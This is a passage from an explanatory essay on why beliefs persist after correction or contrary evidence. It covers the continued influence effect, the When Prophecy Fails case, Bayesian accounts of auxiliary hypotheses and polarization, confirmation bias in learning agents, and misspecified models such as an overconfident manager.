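A retraction can also leave a gap in someone's understanding of an event. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implied that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet. A later one corrected this, and the participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still mentioned the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that people do this even when they demonstrably remember the correction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

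People who read the correction rely on the liquids less than people who don't. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (2022) reports that those who read it often still rely on the liquids more than people who never heard of them. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better if it supplied another cause, such as arson.

Part of the effect may be reasonable, because the correction withdraws the claim about the liquids but leaves the explosions unexplained. Suppose the first report leaves a reader with odds of 2 to 1 that there were liquids in the closet. Explosions are five times as probable if the liquids were there, so reading about them raises her odds to 10 to 1. She then reads that the closet was empty, a statement she thinks is 20 times as probable if the closet really was empty. Her odds fall to 1 to 2, so she should still think there is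 a 33% chance that the liquids were there. If she also learns that an arsonist used petrol, which would have caused explosions with or without the liquids, the explosions are no longer evidence for the liquids. Her odds then fall to 2 to 20, or a probability of about 9%.

This can't be the whole explanation, since some people say that the closet was empty and then blame the fire on liquids stored in it. One account is that they fail to retrieve the correction when they answer the question. Another is that they build a mental model of the event as they read and never fully revise it, because removing the liquids would leave the fire without a cause.

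Hey, Schaper, and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these accounts on 435 people, using a story about a company accused of poisoning a town's water. Either a respected journalist or an unreliable blogger made the accusation, and either a journalist or a blogger withdrew it. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others only afterwards. If the problem lies in retrieval, credibility should matter in both cases, because all participants knew how credible the sources were before giving their final judgements.

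Credibility mattered only for people who knew about it before they read the story. For them, a credible accuser did more lasting damage and a credible retractor repaired more of it. Hey and colleagues also asked questions during the story to track how people understood it. People's understanding just after the retraction accounted for all of the accuser's influence on their final judgements and part of the retractor's. This is good evidence that much of the effect arises while people are reading, though the researchers' account doesn't explain all their results. The study also shows that distrust can matter for news, even if it didn't explain Anderson's results. Readers have less reason to change their minds when they consider the source of a correction unreliable.

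Corrections also seem to work better when they remind readers of the original claim. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), retracted claims continued to influence readers of a new set of stories, but less so when the correction repeated the claim. The reminder probably makes the contradiction easier to notice.

### How much survives a correction

Estimates of the effect vary widely. *Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections had a large effect, but corrected people still believed the false claim more than people who had never heard it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average corrected person believed the claim more strongly than 77% to 86% of the people who had never heard it. More of the belief survived when people had thought of reasons for the false claim, which is consistent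 with the firefighter experiments.

Researchers later disagreed about how much corrections help with false claims about science. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 75 studies and found an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) challenged this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín say they pooled research on belief updating, perseverance, debunking and continued influence. Participants do different tasks in these experiments, so it isn't clear what the average measures. Simmons (2025) argues more broadly in *Meaningless Means #4* that such averages mean very little because they nearly always include badly designed studies.

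The effect also depends on the kind of belief. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read an accusation against someone and then a retraction. The accusation at first made them think much worse of the person. After the retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect and the other two found none, and the combined result was inconclusive. Perhaps this is because an account of a fire needs a cause, whereas an impression of someone makes sense without any particular misdeed.

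### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the most famous case of a belief growing stronger after its prediction failed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The saucers didn't come, and early that morning Martin said she had received a new message that her group had spread so much light that God had spared the world.

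According to the book, the group avoided recruiting before the prophecy failed, but afterwards became more convinced and sought publicity. Festinger explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which the followers supposedly relieved by converting others. If the book were right, their belief would be self-reinforcing, since they took the flood's failure to arrive as proof of their own importance.

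In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared this story with newly unsealed research notes in Festinger's papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's aliens had been telling her to spread the word since April, and her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had published the prophecy in a magazine in September. Before the flood was due, the researchers themselves watched Laughead and others trying hard to convert some visiting teenagers, who were told they were among only 144,000 people to be saved.

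The researchers also gave the group reasons to believe. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. A paid observer made up a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the observer's arrival as independent confirmation. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the world being spared.

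According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group. People who see strangers arrive with visions that match a prophecy have some reason to take the prophecy more seriously, and Martin's followers didn't know that psychologists had invented the visions. The case is therefore poor evidence about how people respond to a failed prophecy when nobody is encouraging them.

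The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the prophecy. Kelly also cites studies finding that a failed prediction left one Baha'i group smaller and less committed, and that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive because the ones that collapse are harder to find and study.

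Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also doubts that the study's flaws do much damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which he treats as a separate question. Kelly responds to the point about UFOs that the book's own test was whether people kept believing in this particular prophecy.

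Both can be right about Martin's circle. Laughead later suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly counts this as backing down, but it also lets the prophecy count as partly true. He and Martin stopped believing in the flood and the rescue but still believed that aliens were sending messages, although the prophecy's failure was evidence against the messages too.

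## When is it reasonable to explain away evidence against a belief?

Dorothy Martin's followers stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens. Astronomers once saved a theory in much the same way, and they were right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Within a year or so, astronomers had seen that planet, Neptune, through a telescope. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explains Mercury's orbit without it.

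The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no hypothesis yields predictions by itself. It needs *auxiliary hypotheses*, background assumptions about things like the instruments and what else might be affecting the result. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, which means that a person can keep any belief if she changes enough of the others.

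### Sharing out the blame

Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that Bayes' rule determines how to divide the blame. To apply this to the woman with the cold remedy, suppose she is 90% sure that the remedy shortens colds and, separately, 60% sure that her bottle is still fresh. If she is right about both, 5% of her colds will last more than a week. Otherwise, 70% will. Her next cold lasts nine days.

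| | Before | Chance of a long cold | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy works, bottle fresh | 54% | 5% | 8% |
| Remedy works, bottle stale | 36% | 70% | 72% |
| Remedy useless, bottle fresh | 6% | 70% | 12% |
| Remedy useless, bottle stale | 4% | 70% | 8% |

Her confidence in the remedy falls only from 90% to 80%, while her confidence in the bottle falls from 60% to 20%. She blames the bottle, as she should given what she believed beforehand. If she had been 60% sure of the remedy and 90% sure of the bottle, she would have blamed the remedy instead.

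Her excuse that the bottle was stale was reasonable when she made it, but what she does next matters more, because the excuse will seal her belief if she never checks it. If she keeps using the same bottle, her confidence in the remedy can't fall below 78%, however many long colds she has, because the bottle may be stale and a stale bottle doesn't test the remedy. If she opens a new bottle for each cold, and each has a 60% chance of being fresh, five long colds in a row will lower her confidence to 13%. She could also ask a pharmacist to test the first bottle. If it was fresh, her confidence should drop to 39%, and if it was stale, her confidence should go back up to 90%.

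People seem to respond to this difference between one excuse and many. Gershman describes an experiment by Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker in which people learned about members of a group who didn't fit its stereotype. They revised the stereotype more when the contrary traits were spread across many members than when a few members had them all. People can explain away a few odd members with one excuse, that they are exceptions.

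An excuse also has to make the failure likely. If a stale bottle were only slightly weaker, so that 20% of colds treated with it lasted more than a week, the nine-day cold should have lowered her confidence in the remedy to 59%. Gershman makes the strong assumption that whatever replaces the failed auxiliary would have made the surprising result almost certain. He defends it as a description of how people think. For example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something else was blocking it, rather than accept that it was unreliable. He claims that a perfectly rational agent with such expectations would also be hard to persuade, but not that people are therefore rational.

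### How two careful people can move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people who follow Bayes' rule can respond to the same evidence by moving in opposite directions, but only if they disagree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. They may disagree about this because the evidence also depends on something else, about which they have different beliefs. For instance, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

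The same reasoning can produce the polarisation that the 1979 death-penalty experiment seemed to find. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. An opponent is 80% sure that it doesn't deter murder, and 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer if the experts are right, but could reach either answer if the experts are wrong, because their bias would distort the research.

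The supporter and the opponent then read one study on each side. Two studies will disagree half the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right, so the disagreement is evidence that the experts are wrong. Because each reader thinks the experts are on the other side, this evidence supports what each already believes. The supporter should go from 80% to 88% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and the opponent from 20% to 12%.

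This explanation works only because the model assumes each reader believes that the experts disagree with her, and nobody asked the students in the 1979 study whether they believed this. Jern and colleagues say only that the data can't rule such assumptions out. Their model also fails to predict that supporters who read the favourable study first reported becoming slightly more favourable still after they read the unfavourable one. Since later experiments mostly found that people's opinions did not move apart, there may be little polarisation to explain.

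Jern and colleagues used invented diseases for more control. They showed 417 people a chart of how common each of four diseases was among patients with certain symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, and people judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably a mistake, so people should have become surer of their first answer.

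When the researchers also asked people which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class. In a condition where people should have become less sure, 63% did, compared with 39% of the controls. But without the extra question, people in the first condition most often became less sure, which was wrong. People's reasoning responded to the right things, though many still got the answer wrong.

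More evidence may not lead such people to agree. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, even ideally rational agents who share an endless stream of evidence can still polarise.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Kelly who studied Martin's group) defends a more familiar habit. He starts with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised as a puzzle: if my belief is true, any evidence against it is misleading, and I should ignore misleading evidence, so I may ignore any evidence against my belief.

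This reasoning is mistaken because new evidence can remove my justification for the belief, and with it my reason for calling the evidence misleading. Kelly adds that the opinions of someone who reasoned this way would depend on the order in which she got her evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, she would side with whichever one she happened to consult first.

Kelly thinks people usually pay more attention to unwelcome evidence and search it for flaws, which is better than ignoring it. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, hearing an argument that human beings have immortal souls. Because Cebes doubts the conclusion, he examines the argument unusually closely and finds that one of its terms changes meaning halfway through. He would have missed this flaw if he had liked the conclusion, but it is as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if a believer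 had found it. Scientists behave similarly when they spend their time on results that their theory can't explain rather than on those it can.

Even correct criticisms can mislead a reader if she looks harder for flaws in the evidence she dislikes. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and four on each side have a serious flaw. She finds three of the four flawed studies on the side she dislikes and one of the four on the side she likes. After she discards these, nine studies support her view and seven oppose it. If each supporting study doubles the odds on her view and each opposing study halves them, she will multiply the odds by four, although the evidence is balanced.

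Kelly accepts a version of this objection. He says that a person who doesn't know about the habit can reasonably trust the evidence she ends up with, just as someone can reasonably think badly of a stranger if his only informant has secretly held back everything good about the stranger. But he concedes a lot when he says that people who learn about the habit, which includes anyone who has read his paper, should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

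Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, thinks that these defences leave out the most troubling cases, in which people can predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could have predicted which one he would form at each university. An ordinary Bayesian can't expect evidence she hasn't seen to move her in a particular direction, because if she expects good evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident already.

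Dorst replies that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't tell exactly how she should respond to it. In his example, someone sees a few letters with gaps between them and has to say whether any word fits. If she finds a word, she knows the answer. If she doesn't, there may be no word or she may have missed it, so her confidence that a word fits should stay near 50%. Her confidence therefore rises a lot when she finds a word and falls only a little when she doesn't.

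Suppose someone is trying to solve a set of puzzles, half of which have a solution, and she finds half of the solutions. A quarter of the time, she becomes certain that the puzzle can be solved. If her confidence drops to 45% the rest of the time, it will average about 59%, though only 50% of the puzzles can be solved. Looking for flaws in an argument is similar, because finding a flaw is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Someone who finds it easier to spot flaws in her opponents' arguments will drift towards her own side, even if each search was a sensible way to look for the truth.

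One reply is that she could track how many solutions she misses. If she knew that she finds half of the solutions that exist, each failure should lower her confidence that there is one to 33%, and her average confidence would stay at 50%. This is a good answer for word puzzles, where she can look up the solutions, but people who read political arguments rarely get to check how many flaws they missed. Still, a person who can predict the drift can allow for it at the end, as Kelly recommends. Dorst's defence of each step is stronger than his defence of the outcome, which he himself calls a tragedy.

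### When a biased learner earns more

The defences so far concern whether a belief fits the evidence, but a biased belief might also be useful. In *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated players who choose between slot machines and see what both machines pay. Some players had the bias described earlier and learned faster from results that favoured their choice. They often won more than unbiased players.

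The reason is that choices are noisy. A player who thinks that one machine is slightly better will still sometimes pick the other, and she will do so less often if the difference seems large. In a standard model, she picks the machine she prefers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/β))

where the gap is the difference between her two estimates and β measures the noise. Suppose the machines pay 65% and 35% of the time and β is 0.3. An unbiased player estimates the gap correctly at 0.30 and picks the better machine about 73% of the time. With learning rates of 0.35 for favourable results and 0.15 for unfavourable ones, her estimates will settle at roughly 0.77 and 0.23 if she comes to prefer the right machine. The gap is now 0.54, and she picks the better machine about 86% of the time. Both of her estimates are wrong, but they are wrong in a helpful direction.

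Across many pairs of machines, the biased players earned an average of 1.6% to 5.5% more than a learner who averaged all past payouts, depending on the noise. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the idea to groups.

The bias brought no gain when players always picked the machine they thought better. It also has to be moderate, because a player who is too biased can settle on the wrong machine and stay there. Lefebvre and colleagues derive a formula for when this can happen if choices have no noise. For machines that pay 65% and 35% of the time, it can happen once a player learns more than about 1.9 times as fast from favourable results as from unfavourable ones. A learner therefore needn't be very biased to be at risk, although noise in her choices helps her escape.

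The result also depends on players seeing what both machines paid. If they see only what their own choice paid, learning faster from good news helps when both machines pay less than half the time and hurts when both pay more. Palminteri and Lebreton also note that biased learners expect more reward than they will get, which could hurt someone deciding whether to play at all.

The extra winnings don't make the player's beliefs better supported. She could get the same benefit by keeping accurate estimates and exaggerating the difference only when she chooses. If people can't do that, the bias may be a good way to cope with noise, just as an animal that rarely meets a predator can still do well to run from every rustle.

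### Protection and sealing

The woman with the remedy could blame her long cold on a stale bottle. Suppose she instead reads about a clinical trial that found the remedy useless, and suspects that drug companies rigged it. Before the trial, she thought there was an 85% chance that the remedy worked and nobody was hiding it, a 5% chance that it worked and the companies were hiding it, and a 10% chance that it was useless. The chance of a negative trial is 5% in the first case and 95% in each of the other two.

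The trial should lower her confidence in the remedy from 90% to 49%, and raise her confidence in the plot from 5% to 26%. With more negative trials, her confidence in the remedy will level off at 33%, and nearly all of it will depend on the plot. The same arithmetic kept her at 78% when she blamed the bottle. Gershman treats conspiracy theories like other hypotheses, and thinks that believing one is rational if it predicts the evidence well enough to make up for its complexity. That seems right as a starting point, since companies do sometimes mislead the public. The tobacco industry, for example, spent years undermining trust in research on the harms of smoking.

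The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge an excuse by the predictions it leads to. He thought that scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it, and that this is healthy as long as the changes produce new predictions, some of which come true. The stale-bottle excuse passes the first half of this test because it implies that a fresh bottle will work. The plot could pass too, if it led her to predict that the companies had hidden a favourable trial and someone then found the trial. The plot fails the test if she only ever adds to it after bad news.

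This test takes time. Vulcan was as specific a proposal as Neptune, and for years people thought they had seen it. It was reasonable for Le Verrier to propose it, and an excuse can be worth investigating even if it turns out to be false.

The plot also becomes less probable as it grows. When the pharmacist agrees with the trial, she must be part of the plot, and so must the regulator and the university. If each new member has a 50% chance of being involved, given that the others are, a plot that needs five more members is only about 3% as probable as the original. Gershman gives Holocaust denial as an example. Deniers have to explain what happened to six million European Jews. If they say these people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration records don't show it, and if they say the records are false, they have to explain who falsified them and why.

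A believer can avoid this penalty by assuming from the start that the plotters control everyone who might contradict her. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, whom Gershman quotes, observe that people who credit plotters with such powers have little reason to listen to debunkers, who may be working for the plotters. The pharmacist can check the bottle, but the woman can dismiss anyone who checks the plot by saying that the plotters control them.

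In the 1920s, physicists disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, but Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested Pettersson's assistants instead of simply dismissing them as careless. Under conditions in which no particles could appear, they reported flashes at the same rate as before.

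Someone who believes in an all-powerful plot against a remedy may say that the plotters arranged a negative trial. If a negative result is equally likely whether the plot exists or the remedy is useless, its likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. She may then treat the trial as no evidence against the plot, but she can't treat it as evidence for the plot over a useless remedy. Her reasons for favoring the plot must come from somewhere else, and it is fair to ask what they are.

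Jern and colleagues describe a pattern of belief that no background assumption can justify. A gambler becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. This breaks the rules of probability, because a person's present confidence should equal the average of her confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. The possible results therefore can't all raise her confidence. The woman makes this mistake if a favourable trial would make her more confident in the remedy and so would an unfavourable one, because it "proves" how frightened the companies are. Even in Dorst's word puzzles, failing to find a word slightly lowers confidence that there is one.

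This test catches the most extreme self-reinforcing beliefs, but not those that merely resist evidence. Someone who becomes more confident after supporting evidence and doesn't budge after contrary evidence also breaks the averaging rule, but this is harder to detect because her confidence may be falling by an amount too small to notice.

Some people protect their beliefs by choosing whom to listen to. *From belief polarization to echo chambers* argues that where deception is common, joining a group that shuts out opposing sources may be a person's best defence. She can't check everything herself, and ignoring known liars is sensible. But this protects her only if the sources she lets in are more reliable than those she keeps out, and the group would feel just as safe to her if they were less reliable. She would need a way to compare them that doesn't depend on the group, such as checking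 predictions that both sides made in advance.

### What stubbornness can prove

When someone dismisses contrary evidence, an observer doesn't know how confident that person was beforehand, what else they believed, or how reliable they thought the evidence was. Almost any response could be reasonable under some combination of these. Gershman acknowledges the risk that his theory could therefore explain anything. To test it, researchers would have to measure or control people's beliefs independently, and when he wrote, nobody had done this systematically for auxiliary hypotheses.

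An experiment he ran with Hayley Dorfman and others goes some way towards it. People chose between two mines to find gold. Some knew that a tycoon would occasionally replace whatever was in the mine with gold, and others that a bandit would occasionally replace it with rocks, but neither group knew when this happened. Rocks are better evidence about the mine if only a tycoon interferes, since he never leaves rocks, and gold is better evidence if only a bandit does. People learned more from rocks in the tycoon's mines than in the bandit's, as they should have. Overall, they also learned more from gold than from rocks, which under the theory would have to come from their outlook on life.

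This changes how much the earlier experiments prove. The death-penalty study selected people who already disagreed, so different background beliefs could explain some of how they treated the evidence. The students who read about firefighters are much harder to defend. Each saw a randomly assigned pattern, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs, yet they still disagreed after learning that the cases were invented. An auxiliary hypothesis can explain why a person discounts evidence against her belief, but these students no longer had any evidence for theirs.

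## How does one wrong assumption corrupt everything else an agent learns?

When a prediction fails, Bayes' rule most reduces a person's confidence in the assumptions she was least sure of, which is why the woman with the cold remedy suspected her bottle. It can't reduce her confidence in an assumption she is completely certain of, so if that assumption is false, she will wrongly revise her other beliefs to explain the failure. She can reason faultlessly from then on and still learn falsehoods about things she had no opinion on at the start.

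An agent with a wrong assumption may have a misspecified model, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities she considers. Economists have worked out which false belief such an agent will settle on, and what happens when her own actions change the evidence.

### The best-fitting error

The walker described earlier thought that a harmless dog was either openly dangerous, and would be calm at half of their meetings, or biding its time, and would be calm at 90% of them. The dog was actually calm at 95% of them.

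Statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how badly a hypothesis fits. For each observation, they take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the hypothesis, then average over the observations that really occur. A hypothesis that predicts perfectly scores 0. The "half the time" hypothesis scores 0.49 and the "biding its time" hypothesis scores 0.017. The difference is about 0.48, so a typical meeting multiplies the odds in favour of "biding its time" by e^0.48, or roughly 1.6. Twenty such meetings multiply them by about 14,000.

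The walker only watches, whereas most agents also act, and their actions determine what they see. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can come to rest. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are the best ones given her belief, and her belief is the best fit, among those she considers possible, to the outcomes of those actions. For a single agent, the best-fitting hypothesis θ is the one that minimises

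K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × E[ ln( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ]

σ(x) is how often she takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability according to the hypothesis. E is the average over the outcomes that actually occur. Each action's error is weighted by σ(x), so a hypothesis can be very wrong about an action she never takes without fitting her evidence any worse.

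One example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. Both performances depend only on luck, so her feedback has no effect. But an unusually good performance is usually followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The instructor overlooks this and assumes that, luck aside, any change comes from what she said.

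Suppose performances average 0 and about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. At first the teacher praises everything above 0 and criticises everything below. Students she praises then get worse by 0.8 on average, and students she criticises improve by 0.8, so she concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. She now has a reason to criticise good performances too, but she dislikes being unfair and feels a penalty of twice the score when she does, so she criticises only those below 0.8. The performances she still praises are exceptional and are followed by larger drops, which makes praise look even worse. Her cutoff gradually rises to about 0.88, where she criticises 81% of performances. Praise now seems to lower the next score by 1.4 and criticism to raise it by 0.3, and with these estimates she has no reason to move the cutoff again.

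Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which can involve more than one action. In another of their examples, a seller could sell 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, or 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20. She wrongly assumes that each one-unit rise in price loses her at most 3.5 sales, when it really loses her 4, and that she could sell at most 40 units even at a price of 0. If she always charges 2, the best fit to her sales is 40 minus three times the price. This predicts 10 sales at the higher price, for earnings of 100, so she raises the price and sells only 2. She goes back to the lower price, but as sales data from that price accumulate, they outweigh the few bad results at 10 in her estimates, and the higher price looks better again. In equilibrium she charges 10 once in every 36 periods, so she keeps seeing evidence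 against her assumption but never corrects it.

### A manager who overrates herself

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied an agent who is certain that her ability is higher than it is, and who has to learn about something else. In their simplest version, her output is

q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is her ability, φ stands for her circumstances, e is her action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match the circumstances. For example, a could be a manager's ability, φ her assistant's skill, and e the amount of freedom she gives him. She should give a skilled assistant more freedom, and she loses output by giving him either too much or too little.

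The paper's model includes luck and a smooth loss. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example leaves out luck and sets the loss, L, to k times the mismatch. With k at 0.5, each point of mismatch lowers output by half a point. The manager's ability and the assistant's skill are both 0, which we can take as average. The manager is sure that her own ability is 2, but she starts out with the correct opinion of her assistant.

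She gives him a freedom of 0, which is exactly right, and expects an output of 2 but gets 0. Since she can't doubt her own ability, she looks for a level of his skill that would explain the result and finds −1.33. She thinks that with an assistant that weak, the team could have produced 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, and that she lost the 0.67 by giving him too much freedom.

She therefore gives him less. This really does cost her 0.67, because the freedom no longer matches his skill, but she thinks it does now and expects an output of 0.67. She gets −0.67, and decides that he must be even worse than she thought:

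| Freedom she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | New estimate of his skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| −1.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.22 |
| −2.22 | −0.22 | −1.11 | −2.81 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Her belief stops falling at −4, where her actions produce, on average, the outcomes she expects. Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief stable. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, her beliefs will converge to it with probability 1 even when luck also affects outcomes.

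On the way down, her belief about the assistant was self-reinforcing. She blamed him for the poor results at −1.33, which came from her own tight control. Learning harmed her because she could act on what she learned. If she had been unable to change how much freedom she gave him, she would have stopped at −1.33, and her low opinion of him would have done her no harm.

### Why underrating oneself does less damage

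The final error follows from the definition of a stable belief. Let Δ be the amount by which the manager misjudges her ability. Because she matches her action to her estimate φ, she expects no loss from a mismatch and an output of Δ + φ. With true ability and skill at 0, she gets −k times the size of her error. Her estimate is negative, so this equals kφ. Setting the two equal gives

Δ + φ = kφ, so φ = −Δ/(1 − k)

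An underconfident manager, who thinks her ability is −Δ, expects −Δ + φ. Her estimate of the assistant is too high, so she gets −kφ:

−Δ + φ = −kφ, so φ = Δ/(1 + k)

With Δ = 2 and k = 0.5, the underconfident manager expects an output of −2 and gets 0. She concludes that her assistant is brilliant, raising her estimate of him to 4, and gives him far too much freedom. Output then falls to −2 instead of rising to 2 as she expected. She lowers her estimate to 1.33, which is closer to the truth, and it stays there. Both managers lose output by acting on a false belief, and both blame the loss on the assistant being weaker than they had thought. That inference misleads a manager who already underrates him, but it helps the underconfident manager because she had come to overrate him.

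The gap between them grows as mismatches become more expensive. With Δ = 2:

| Cost per point of mismatch (k) | Overconfident: final error | Output lost | Underconfident: final error | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In this model, an overconfident manager ends up further from the truth when each mistake lowers her output more, though one might expect her to learn better. She has more lost output to blame on her assistant. Heidhues and colleagues prove this for a wider class of cases. They also prove that an underconfident agent never loses more than Δ, while an overconfident one can lose any multiple of Δ.

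They compare their model to the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" described by the management scholars Jean-François Manzoni and Jean-Louis Barsoux, in which a manager responds to an employee's disappointing work by controlling him more closely and giving him duller tasks. The employee loses motivation, and his work gets worse. Like the case of Argyris's manager, this one is partly self-fulfilling because the employee changes. In their model, however, the employee's skill never changes, so the manager's opinion of him is simply false. The other parallels they draw, such as a government that responds to drug problems with ever harsher policies, are plausible but anecdotal.

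A manager like this may also give up too soon. Suppose she could take another job worth −1. She should stay, because her team could produce 0, but after enough disappointment she thinks it can produce only −2, and she leaves. Her overconfidence makes her quit, even though overconfident people have a reputation for sticking with things too long. She is still overconfident when she starts the next job.

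### How much depends on being certain

Few people are certain of their own ability, so Heidhues and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which the manager starts out unsure of hers. She sees the team's output and gets a rough impression, biased in her favour, of how much she contributed compared with her assistant. She still ends up with the same inflated view of herself and the same low view of him. The bias is realistic. When researchers asked married couples what share of the household chores they each did, a couple's answers typically added up to more than 100%.

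A wrong assumption is sometimes harmless. Suppose the manager only has to decide how hard to work, and the best choice depends on the team's total ability. She overrates herself by 2 and comes to underrate her assistant by 2, so she gets the total right and works as hard as she should. Heidhues and colleagues show that her errors cancel only when ability and circumstances affect output through a single combined quantity. When she has to tailor her action to her assistant, underrating the assistant can lead her to choose the wrong action.

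### The final belief passes its own test

At −4, the manager could check her beliefs carefully and find nothing wrong. She predicts an average output of −2 and gets it. If we put luck back into the model, she could subtract her prediction from each result and check whether the differences looked like luck. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in the long run, these differences have exactly the distribution she expects luck to have.

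The check works only on the action she takes. If something occasionally forced her to give the assistant a freedom of 0, she would expect an output of 2 − 4 − 0.5 × 4 = −4 and get 0. By her own reasoning, she would infer from those results that his skill is −1.33, but from her usual results that it is −4. Both can't be true, so she would have to question one of her assumptions. But she doesn't give him more freedom because she thinks it would be a waste.

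A general worry that the manager's model might be wrong may not last either. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models agents who fear that none of their hypotheses is true, and whose fear fades when one of those hypotheses explains past results well. The manager's surprises shrink from 2 points to none as her opinion of her assistant approaches −4. By this account, her worry would be strongest when that opinion was nearly right and would fade as it became less accurate.

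### Guessing a hidden number

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the model at the University of Bonn on 171 men, mostly students. They chose men because earlier research had found them more overconfident than women. The participants took a ten-minute intelligence test and, a week later, estimated how they ranked against the others. Seventy-nine overrated themselves, by about 30 percentile points on average; another 79 underrated themselves, by about 20; and 13 were accurate.

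Each man then had four tries at guessing a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a score, which his pay was based on. The score rose with his true rank on the intelligence test and with the hidden number, and fell as his guess got further from the number. The rank represented ability, the number represented circumstances, and k was 0.48, close to the value in the example above. The men had tables showing the combinations of rank and number that would produce each score, so anyone who doubted his rank could look up the alternatives.

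In half of the six rounds, each score depended on the latest guess. In the other half, which served as a control, the scores after the second and third guesses depended only on the first guess, so they told him nothing new. The table shows how far the average guess was from the hidden number:

| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
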